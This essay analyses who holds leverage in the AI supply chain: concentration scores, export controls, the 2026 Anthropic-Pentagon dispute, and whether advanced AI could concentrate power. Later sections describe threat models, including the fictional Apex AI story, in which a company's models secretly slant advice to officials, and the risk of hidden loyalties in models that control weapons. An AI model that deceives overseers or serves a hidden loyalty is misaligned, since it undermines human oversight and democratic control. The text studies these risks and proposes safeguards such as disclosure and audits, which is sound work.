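
The towns would probably have done better to share the cost of one modest backup. Clayton and colleagues estimate that countries could similarly get much of the security they want, with little loss of trade, by finding other sources for the few inputs that a dominant power almost completely controls. The countries would still have to agree on who pays for the backup and who controls it.

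### When the state becomes the supplier

A government can also own the supplier permanently. Publicly owned utilities and cooperatives supply all the electricity in Nebraska. They have no shareholder profits to spend on getting a law like House Bill 6 passed, and voters elect the boards that run many of them. This works partly because the boards are small and answer to courts and a legislature that they don't control.

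In Russia, state ownership put more of the supply under one political authority. A state environmental agency threatened to withdraw Shell's licence for the Sakhalin-2 gas project in 2006, and Shell then sold a controlling stake to Gazprom. Rosneft, once a minor producer, became Russia's largest oil company after it took over most of Yukos. Yukos's main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had funded political opposition that the Kremlin did not control. Whatever he had done to get rich, his fall also weakened opposition to the president.

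Much weaker powers can also serve a government's political interests. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow argues that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general means of subsidising favoured industries. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, the Trump administration used the act to offer $42 million for a gas pipeline that New York officials opposed. A Republican congressman in a very close race there joined the announcement. The article also reports that Vice President JD Vance promised support for a Texas oil refinery while campaigning for the Republican candidate for the Senate.

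Congress set aside $1 billion without specifying what it was for, which left the choice of projects to the administration. The administration said the projects would strengthen national security and reduce energy costs, and some of them may.

Guriev and his co-authors found that governments are more likely to seize oil where political institutions are weak, which is also where a state monopoly is most dangerous. People have less to fear from public control where courts and legislatures are strong, but the government there may be unable to take over a supplier in time, as Truman was.

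Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, the year the fighting in Korea stopped. But it has reauthorised the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and has widened the act's definition of national defence to include disaster relief and the protection of infrastructure.

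## Does anyone control an AI input that others cannot replace?

In February 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the AI company Anthropic three days to change the terms on which it supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon. He threatened to ban the company from defence work as a security risk if it refused, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes both threats. They implied opposite views of whether the Pentagon could do without Claude, since a ban made sense if it could and compulsion if it couldn't.

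Anthropic is only one of many companies in the AI supply chain, and some of the others are much harder to replace.

### From metal to model

AI models depend on chips, which in turn require refined silicon and metals such as gallium. Factories, mostly in Taiwan, use light to print circuits onto the silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce it. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory. Cloud companies put the finished chips into data centres and rent them to AI developers, who use them to train models and run those models for customers.

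Akimitsu scored these steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), using figures available in July 2026. The last column of the table shows 10,000 divided by the index, which is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers with the same score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
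| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest of three firms) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC, of Taiwan) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

By this measure, the companies that make models are the least concentrated part of the AI supply chain, though most public argument about AI monopolies is about them. Akimitsu has no index for AI processors themselves, but Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of them, which would put the score above 7,000. Electricity has no dominant supplier, but adding supply is slow because a new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid.

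### What the index leaves out

Akimitsu adds up the squared market shares of named suppliers only, so the published scores are slight underestimates. TSMC's 90 percent share of advanced packaging gives 8,100, but the score would be 8,200 if a single rival held the other 10 percent.

These figures vary in quality. The gallium figure comes from the US Geological Survey, while those for memory and packaging come from firms that track the industry. The cloud figure measures revenue, not the number of chips each company has. The figure for models is the weakest because it comes from one day's rankings on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models. It doesn't include, for example, someone who uses ChatGPT or a bank that buys directly from Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 percent of activity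 on OpenRouter, but their share of AI use worldwide is probably much lower.

The model market looks far more concentrated when Akimitsu groups developers by country. The country-level index for the most advanced models rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first half of 2026, because nearly all of these models come from the United States or China. A government that refuses to use Chinese models therefore has far fewer suppliers to choose from than the index of 1,150 for individual developers suggests.

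Usage figures don't show what each model can do. They count translating a menu as activity in the same way as finding a flaw in a bank's software. If only one model can find the flaw, its maker is the only supplier for anyone who needs that work, even if its share of the whole market is tiny. Models that are not on sale don't appear in the figures at all, so a company could keep its strongest model for itself and a few partners without changing the index. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work, after briefing government officials on what it could do.

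Although gallium scores almost as high as EUV lithography, it would be much easier to replace. It is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Western refiners handle about a third of the world's refined ore but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing aluminium and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as the world now produces. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan made gallium until cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. Adding recovery equipment to a working refinery is fairly routine, whereas ASML and its partners needed about two decades to develop an EUV machine that chipmakers could use in mass production.

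### Will one developer end up with the whole market?

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra think the market for the most advanced AI models could become extremely concentrated, even though several companies compete in it now. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of their study, gives the enormous cost of training as one of the main reasons.

Suppose training a model costs $1,000 and answering each customer's questions costs almost nothing. A developer with 100 customers must charge each $10 to cover its costs, and a rival with 20 customers must charge $50. The larger company can charge $15 and make a good profit, while the smaller one loses money at that price. If each new model costs several times as much to train as the last, fewer companies can afford to keep competing.

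Korinek and Vipra add that latecomers have trouble getting training data because many websites now block the programs that collect it. They also see growing reasons for developers to merge with chipmakers and with companies that sell AI products. They fear that the companies left after this consolidation could capture their regulators. If AI becomes an essential service like electricity, Korinek and Vipra would forbid a monopoly provider from choosing who gets access, the old rule for innkeepers and ferrymen.

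So far the leading AI companies' models have stayed close in capability. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied on its index, which combines many benchmarks. Google is not far behind. But models with similar benchmark scores can still differ in ways that matter to a particular user. When Epoch graded the two models on tasks from its own work, OpenAI's scored 17 points lower than Anthropic's.

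Users can also turn to open-weight models, which the developer can't take back. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

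These gaps limit what a developer of closed models can demand, because the participation constraint means that a customer will concede no more than it would lose by switching to an open model. A company that uses AI to draft letters would lose very little by going back to the quality of three months ago, so it would concede very little. A company defending its network against attackers who have the newest model might concede much more to avoid falling six months behind. Both would still need chips to run the model they had downloaded, so they would still depend on the more concentrated steps of the supply chain.

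All this evidence is about the present, while Korinek and Vipra's argument is about where rising costs will lead. Three or four companies could stay level for years before one of them runs out of money. The gaps are also measured between open-weight models and closed models that the public can use. If the leading developers keep better models to themselves, the real gap is wider.

### Who controls the chips?

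ASML needs the Dutch government's permission to export EUV machines. In 2019 the government, under pressure from Washington, declined to renew a licence for a machine that a Chinese chipmaker had ordered, and ASML lost the sale. The United States also has leverage over ASML because the machines contain American technology, including a light source developed in San Diego.

In May 2020 the US government ruled that foreign factories using American equipment needed its permission to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC used such equipment, and it stopped supplying Huawei that September, although Huawei was its second-largest customer and brought in about a seventh of its revenue.

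In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the government restricted those as well. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from one of the slower chips in return for export licences. In December President Trump said the company could sell a much stronger chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for these sales, so the company clearly has some influence in Washington. But it needed the government's permission to sell, so it was in a weak position to threaten anyone.

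ASML, TSMC and Nvidia wanted to make sales that their governments prevented. The companies control the technology and earn the profits, but the states that can tell them whom to supply have most of the leverage over foreign countries. Farrell and Newman's theory of chokepoints would predict this. The United States can't exercise this leverage entirely on its own, however. In 2023 it had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies also make essential equipment, to tighten their own export rules.

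No state controls the whole chain either. China began licensing gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The price outside China then rose sharply. China has since paused the ban.

Having several indispensable suppliers in a supply chain also limits what each can get. Suppose a finished chip is worth 100 to its buyer, and any one of four suppliers could stop production and so threaten the buyer with the loss of the whole 100. The buyer won't give up more than 100 in total, so whatever one supplier extracts leaves less for the other three. Suppliers also need each other. Nvidia has no chips to sell unless TSMC makes them, and ASML has only a handful of customers for its best machines, with TSMC among the largest.

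The American controls were meant mainly to slow China's progress, not to win a concession, so their success is hard to judge. Chinese developers still produce the best open-weight models, but nobody knows how good those models would be if the developers could buy as many chips as they wanted. Chips already in a data centre keep working after a cut-off, so the harm grows gradually as competitors install newer ones, and the target has time to look for substitutes. By late 2025 engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made a working chip.

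### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. By July 2025 Anthropic had a top-secret security clearance and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Other contractors, including Palantir, had built products around Anthropic's models. Palantir's Maven system analyses intelligence and helps select targets. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude.

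Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change a model or shut it down once the model was on military systems. Musk's SpaceX, by contrast, could cut off Starlink terminals in the middle of a battle.

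In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon got worse after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called this a routine question, but Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, saw it as a sign that Claude might refuse to work in the next operation. In a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026), he described the leadership's alarm at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". A senior official had already threatened in February to cut ties, but said there would have to be an "orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in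 AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said the Pentagon had many other vendors, and set his deadline. Amodei refused publicly two days later. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that already used them, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The following week he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers that might compromise its systems.

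### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, since the two laws have separate routes of appeal.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and that Hegseth had gone beyond the law he relied on. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect, but it argued that it could no longer trust the company.

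The Washington case concerned the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the appeals court there declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court contrasted a contained financial risk to one company with the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. On September 25, the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk to national security.

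Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but it can't stop its contractors from using Claude for everything else. In the California case, the government backed away from Hegseth's broader ban, and JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explains that the ban has no legal effect.

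### Who should set the terms?

The case for the government starts from accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. It objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", as AFPI's Joel Thayer put it. The government also had a practical worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits, which would make it hard for commanders to plan.

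Anthropic answers that a seller can decide what it sells, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses might not protect Americans from them. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in asking for the rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

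Anthropic's power over the Pentagon depends largely on whether the Pentagon could get AI as good as Claude elsewhere. If Anthropic were the only possible supplier, its two conditions, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, would in effect be national policy, and there would be a strong case for Congress to decide them instead. If other companies will sell without the conditions, Anthropic is closer to the painter in Hayek's example, who can turn down a commission without coercing anybody. But then its refusal only keeps Claude from being used for these purposes, since the Pentagon can use other companies' AI.

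The government's leverage over Anthropic came mostly from its power over other companies. In the California case, Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any vendor, but objected to the attempt to drive away Anthropic's other customers. More than a hundred of them had contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic said that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement.

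### How badly did the Pentagon need Claude?

At first the Pentagon needed Claude quite badly. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that American forces went on using it in the war with Iran after Trump's order. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American explains that staff had to remove Claude from each system separately and that any replacement had to pass strict security reviews. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote that they were "very close".

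Six months later the Pentagon needed Claude much less. On September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Musk's company xAI, much faster, though he had a strong incentive to say so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government computers, but blamed missing features on those computers, such as the ability to build AI agents, rather than the replacement models.

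Michael said it was a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever company made it. The whole model market scored about 1,150 on Akimitsu's index, but the Pentagon's classified work had scored close to 10,000. The gap came from the Pentagon's own purchasing and security approvals, not from a shortage of companies able to make a good model. The Pentagon could therefore solve most of the problem in six months, whereas a chipmaker cut off from ASML could not.

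The episode does not fully test whether Claude was indispensable, because Anthropic never stopped supplying it and the Pentagon could keep using it while installing the alternatives. If Claude had disappeared overnight in early March, during a war, the harm might have been serious. But Anthropic could not switch it off, and it gave up most of its leverage by offering an orderly handover.

The Pentagon did not get unrestricted use of Claude, nor did it accept Anthropic's two limits. It evidently preferred six months of disruption to letting a supplier set such conditions, perhaps partly because other suppliers might then have asked for their own.

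The government also kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on April 17, seven weeks after Trump had said of the company's technology that "we don't need it, we don't want it". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Officials who were replacing the older Claude models evidently still wanted the newest one. A developer with the best model available may have leverage over users who need it, but only until a rival catches up.

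## Would control of advanced AI give more power than control of oil or water?

Much like an oil exporter, an AI company that can withhold something useful can demand concessions until its users find a replacement. But many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to give its owner another kind of power as well. They have in mind AI that could do nearly every job a person can, with robots for the physical work. No such AI exists yet, but whoever controlled it might need very little from anyone else.

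### Doing without people

The owner of a town's only well needs someone to run the pump, and guards to keep people out if he locks the well. The guards have relatives who need water, so they may let people in. In Richard Emerson's terms, the owner's need for guards is part of the town's power over him. If he had machines run by advanced AI that could pump the water, guard the well and keep the accounts, he would depend on the town for much less.

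Every dictator so far has needed supporters who could desert him, and oil has never removed this check on a ruler's power. Iranian oil workers went on strike in late 1978, and in February 1979 the shah's expensive army declared itself neutral and let the revolution succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a fully loyal automated army and police force would remove the check. The machines would have to be obedient as well as capable, because a ruler who suspected that his robots had their own aims would have good reason to keep human soldiers.

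The owner of advanced AI could also use it instead of selling it. An oil company can't do much with oil except sell it, and it can't demand more from a buyer than the buyer would lose by refusing. An AI company doesn't face that limit when it uses its AI for its own work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. A company with enough AI workers could attempt something on that scale without persuading thousands of people to take part. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies will have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves, above all to automate the work of their own researchers.

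People ask AI systems for advice, and a company could train its model to give advice that favours the company. Water gives its owner no similar influence, because drinking it doesn't change what a household thinks of him. The bias in a model's advice could also arise by accident if nobody checked how training affected it. 80,000 Hours considers this the least studied part of the argument, and says people's existing defences against persuasion may be good enough.

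A lead in AI might also grow by itself. A company whose AI can do AI research could use it to build a better model, then use that model to build a better one still. People call the extreme version of this an intelligence explosion. It might not happen, or it might slow down and let rivals catch up, in which case several companies would share whatever power AI gives. Even then, ordinary people could lose influence, because employers that no longer need workers have little reason to please them.

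### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the rentier-state argument to AI. A ruler with oil money has less reason to bargain with taxpayers, and Drago and Laine think governments and companies with advanced AI will similarly lose their reasons to invest in people. Schools, roads and honest courts now pay for themselves partly by making citizens more productive, which raises tax revenue. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would get little return from educating anyone.

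Drago and Laine expect companies to first hire fewer junior staff, then replace more senior people as the technology improves. They acknowledge that regulation, unions and high costs could slow this. One sign of the curse would be a change in where governments get their money. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil.

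AI resembles oil in some ways. Both industries need a lot of capital and relatively few workers, and a ruler can choose how widely to share the proceeds. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109 per thousand. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they fear revolt. An autocrat with an automated army would have less reason to fear one, so AI could remove the pressure that helped people in Oman.

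The parallel is weaker in other ways:

- The evidence that oil does political harm is strongest for autocracies. In an established democracy, people who have lost their jobs can still vote to tax AI companies.
- Oil seems to do most political harm where the government collects nearly all the income from it. Private companies own the leading AI models, so a government has to tax owners who can resist. They might check the government's power, but could also gain a great deal of power over it.
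- An oil exporter's customers are mostly abroad and stay rich even if its own people are poor. Many companies that buy AI sell things to the public, who need wages to pay for them. Drago and Laine reply that companies and rich owners could trade mainly with each other. No large modern economy has worked that way.

In some respects AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Oil revenue can replace a ruler's taxes, but advanced AI could also replace the officials who collect them and the soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

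### How Apex AI gets control

80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with a story about a fictional American company, Apex AI. The table compares the story's main steps with the closest real cases.

| What happens | Nearest precedent | What has no precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2029: Apex's AI matches human AI researchers and starts improving itself. Rivals, including Chinese ones, follow within months. | Companies with a long technical lead, such as ASML | A product that does the work of designing its successor |
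| Fearing China, Washington puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. | The Manhattan Project, and regulators who get their facts from the company | Officials who rely on the company's own product for advice |
| 2032: AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, and unemployment rises. | Oil states | A large, varied economy that lives off one industry, with workers who cannot strike |
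| The president proposes blocking Apex's merger with its rival Paradox, which would control 60 percent of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict disaster, and the proposal dies. | Banks' warnings that stricter rules would reduce lending | AI advisers that secretly favour their maker, in ways weaker models cannot detect |
| 2035: The American economy has tripled while others have stagnated. The two companies' systems draft most proposals and filter what council members see. | None | Control of nearly all the information that officials and voters use |

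By the end, the executives could seize the council, but they don't need to, because thousands of slightly slanted recommendations already get them what they want. They dominate politically without ever having threatened to cut anybody off.

The early steps are fairly plausible. A frightened government might well combine AI companies into one organization, and the Pentagon really did rely on a single model for its classified work. The merger is less plausible because Apex has only a third of the seats. Its models would have to mislead the other members without any audit detecting the bias, and the council would have to lack an equally good model from anyone else. That last condition depends on a choice officials made in 2029, when they could still have chosen differently.

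The economy in the 80,000 Hours story also triples between 2029 and 2035. That would require growth of about 20 percent a year, faster than any large economy has grown. 80,000 Hours calls the story very stylised and says events could take many other courses.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether a lead in AI could let one country produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. If every economy grows by the same percentage each year, a country twice as big as its neighbour stays twice as big. But AI could turn output into more workers, who produce more output, so an economy might grow faster as it got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

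Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time in years and k is a constant. Suppose one country produces 60 units and the rest of the world, trading as a single bloc, produces 40. If k is 0.0005, the country grows by 3 percent a year at first and the others by 2 percent.

| Year | Leading country | Everyone else | Leader's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
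| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Output in this formula becomes infinite soon after year 33, so real growth would have to slow before then. But both sides follow the same rule, and the leader pulls away only because it started bigger.

If the leading country stopped trading with the others, it would need to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could take it past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise could give the United States about 70 percent. Breaking off trade would be expensive at first, because no country makes everything it needs, but a fast-growing country might recover the cost quickly.

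Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. They could pay to use American AI, train their own models on its answers, or take apart an imported robot to see how it works. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies competing for business would help build the new machines abroad. The US government could prevent this only by banning very profitable sales.

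Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend their controls on chip exports and outgrow authoritarian countries together. Even then, 51 of 100 equal partners could exclude the other 49, and 26 of those 51 could later exclude the remaining 25. Countries that foresaw this might refuse to start excluding others.

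A single company would have a much harder time. In Davidson's example, it starts with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. It has nine months before a rival catches up. If its machines copied themselves fast enough to double every month, it would have $512 trillion by then. But Davidson estimates that just after AI reaches human level, they would double about once a year, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion. He called success unlikely but "surprisingly plausible", and later added that he found it more plausible if the race began after AI had improved itself well beyond human level. The government would also have to let a private company build enough industry to arm itself.

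### When does a lead last?

Whether a lead in AI grows or fades depends on several opposing effects. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two rival blocs, one of which starts slightly ahead. The model tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. It assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and does what its owners want.

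Wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Meanwhile the follower copies the leader and catches up. When hardware is plentiful and both leads would otherwise fade, the gaps keep growing if

β × ρ > fade rate of the technology lead × fade rate of the lead in use

Here β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much improvements in the technology increase its use. Suppose the leads in technology and use would each otherwise fade by 20 percent a year, which makes the right-hand side 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and even a small lead eventually becomes enormous. A shortage of hardware slows the leader but can also protect it, because the leader can use its extra income to buy more hardware than the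 follower can afford.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's initial advantage lasted between 3 and 24 months. The results depended on the length of that advantage and on how fast investment responded. The follower was on course to catch up in 20 to 24 percent of runs. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was also growing, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

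These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Of the runs with a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included AI that sped up its own improvement. The range for that feature ran from a 30 percent yearly decline to 50 percent yearly growth, so about five-eighths of all runs had it from the start. Roughly 78 percent of the runs with it ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the runs without it. The model gives good reason to watch whether AI research speeds itself up, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

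Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once it is five times poorer than the leader. A medium-strength effort to deny the leader chips and slow its building programme prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6 percent of cases with it. Acting earlier worked better. A follower could make such an effort only if it or its allies controlled something the leader needed, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines.

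Sytsma says that such an advantage does not necessarily let the leader coerce anyone. A country a hundred times poorer than its neighbour might still govern itself, especially if it had nuclear weapons.

### What could still hold a supplier back

Rivals can currently match a leading public model within months, which limits the power its developer can gain from it. This limit weakens as AI speeds up research, because a three-month lead could then matter as much as a lead of several years does now.

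AI developers depend on chipmakers and the owners of data centres. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Data centres are easy to find, can't be moved and need a lot of electricity, so a government can shut one down as easily as it can seize a well. Developers will probably still depend on this hardware after staying ahead in software stops being difficult, because even a brilliant AI would need time, materials and machinery to build its own chip industry. But a government's threat to shut down a data centre is weaker if hospitals, banks and the army all rely on it.

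AI companies have no armed forces, so their leaders could resist arrest no better than the owner of Yukos did. This protects people well from the companies while humans do the fighting. 80,000 Hours warns that once AI controls many of the weapons, a company might give its models a hidden loyalty to its leaders, or a hacker might take control of them. Preventing the company from altering a model once it is on military systems wouldn't remove a loyalty built in earlier. Even if state control of the weapons protected people from the company, a president could commission an AI army that obeys him instead of the law.

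Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object that concentrated power alone doesn't show that catastrophe or permanent loss of control will follow. Someone who predicts either has to explain how the power would do harm and why elections, courts and rivals would fail to correct it. Better AI doesn't by itself weaken this objection, but it does make some explanations easier to believe. The most convincing is probably that AI could replace soldiers, who can refuse orders.

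Experts take the risk of AI concentrating power seriously, but their estimates are hard to interpret. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Those who rated this risk gave it an average 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changed, and 11 percent with practical safeguards. But the category also included unfair sharing of AI's benefits, and a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so an expert could give a high estimate without expecting any company or president to take over.

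### Safeguards designed for AI

Some proposals would extend the innkeeper's old duty to serve everyone to AI companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to the most advanced models. They also want data centres and chip production spread across democracies. An equal-access rule would stop a company from cutting off a newspaper that criticised it, but it wouldn't cover a model the company never sells. Customers with the same model would also still be unequal if one could afford to run a thousand copies and another only ten.

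Governments can also buy from several suppliers. 80,000 Hours suggests writing contracts between governments and AI companies so that no one gets too much influence, and using a second supplier is an obvious way to do that. The council in the Apex story could have asked a rival's model about the merger. But the second model has to be nearly as good as the first, or it may miss what the first conceals. It also has to pass security reviews before anyone needs it. Two suppliers also give less protection if both rent the same data centres.

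Neither safeguard works if officials don't know what a company has built. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies tell selected government agencies what a powerful model can do, and how they have tested it, before they start using it internally. They also recommend that companies restrict which employees can use such models and set up a board to oversee that use. In return, the government could help companies get energy and improve their security. The researchers reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use.

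Disclosure is the most urgent of these proposals, because a regulator can't demand access to a model it has never heard of. But agencies would need staff who could tell whether a company had disclosed everything. And if only the executive branch received the information, a president could learn of a very powerful tool before Congress or the public did. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power, and suggests also giving Congress and outside auditors access to the best models.

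Spreading access to advanced AI is dangerous in a way that sharing oil or water is not. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that it will make it cheaper to design diseases that spread fast and resist treatment. They also calculate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. If only one group had AI that could help make such weapons, fewer people could misuse it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Drago and Laine would respond by strengthening the world's defences, which would also weaken the security argument for keeping AI in a few hands. For diseases, that could mean stockpiling protective equipment and installing germ-killing lights indoors. This is sensible, but defences take years to build, and somebody could release a dangerous model before they were ready.

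Governments can divide control of a model without handing out copies. They could keep the most dangerous models in a few secure places and require approval from the executive, a court and an independent auditor before anyone used them for certain purposes. Auditors could also check every model for hidden loyalties, which would help protect against both a scheming company and an AI with harmful aims of its own. Getting the approvals would take time, and officials who believed they were in a race with China would be tempted to skip them.
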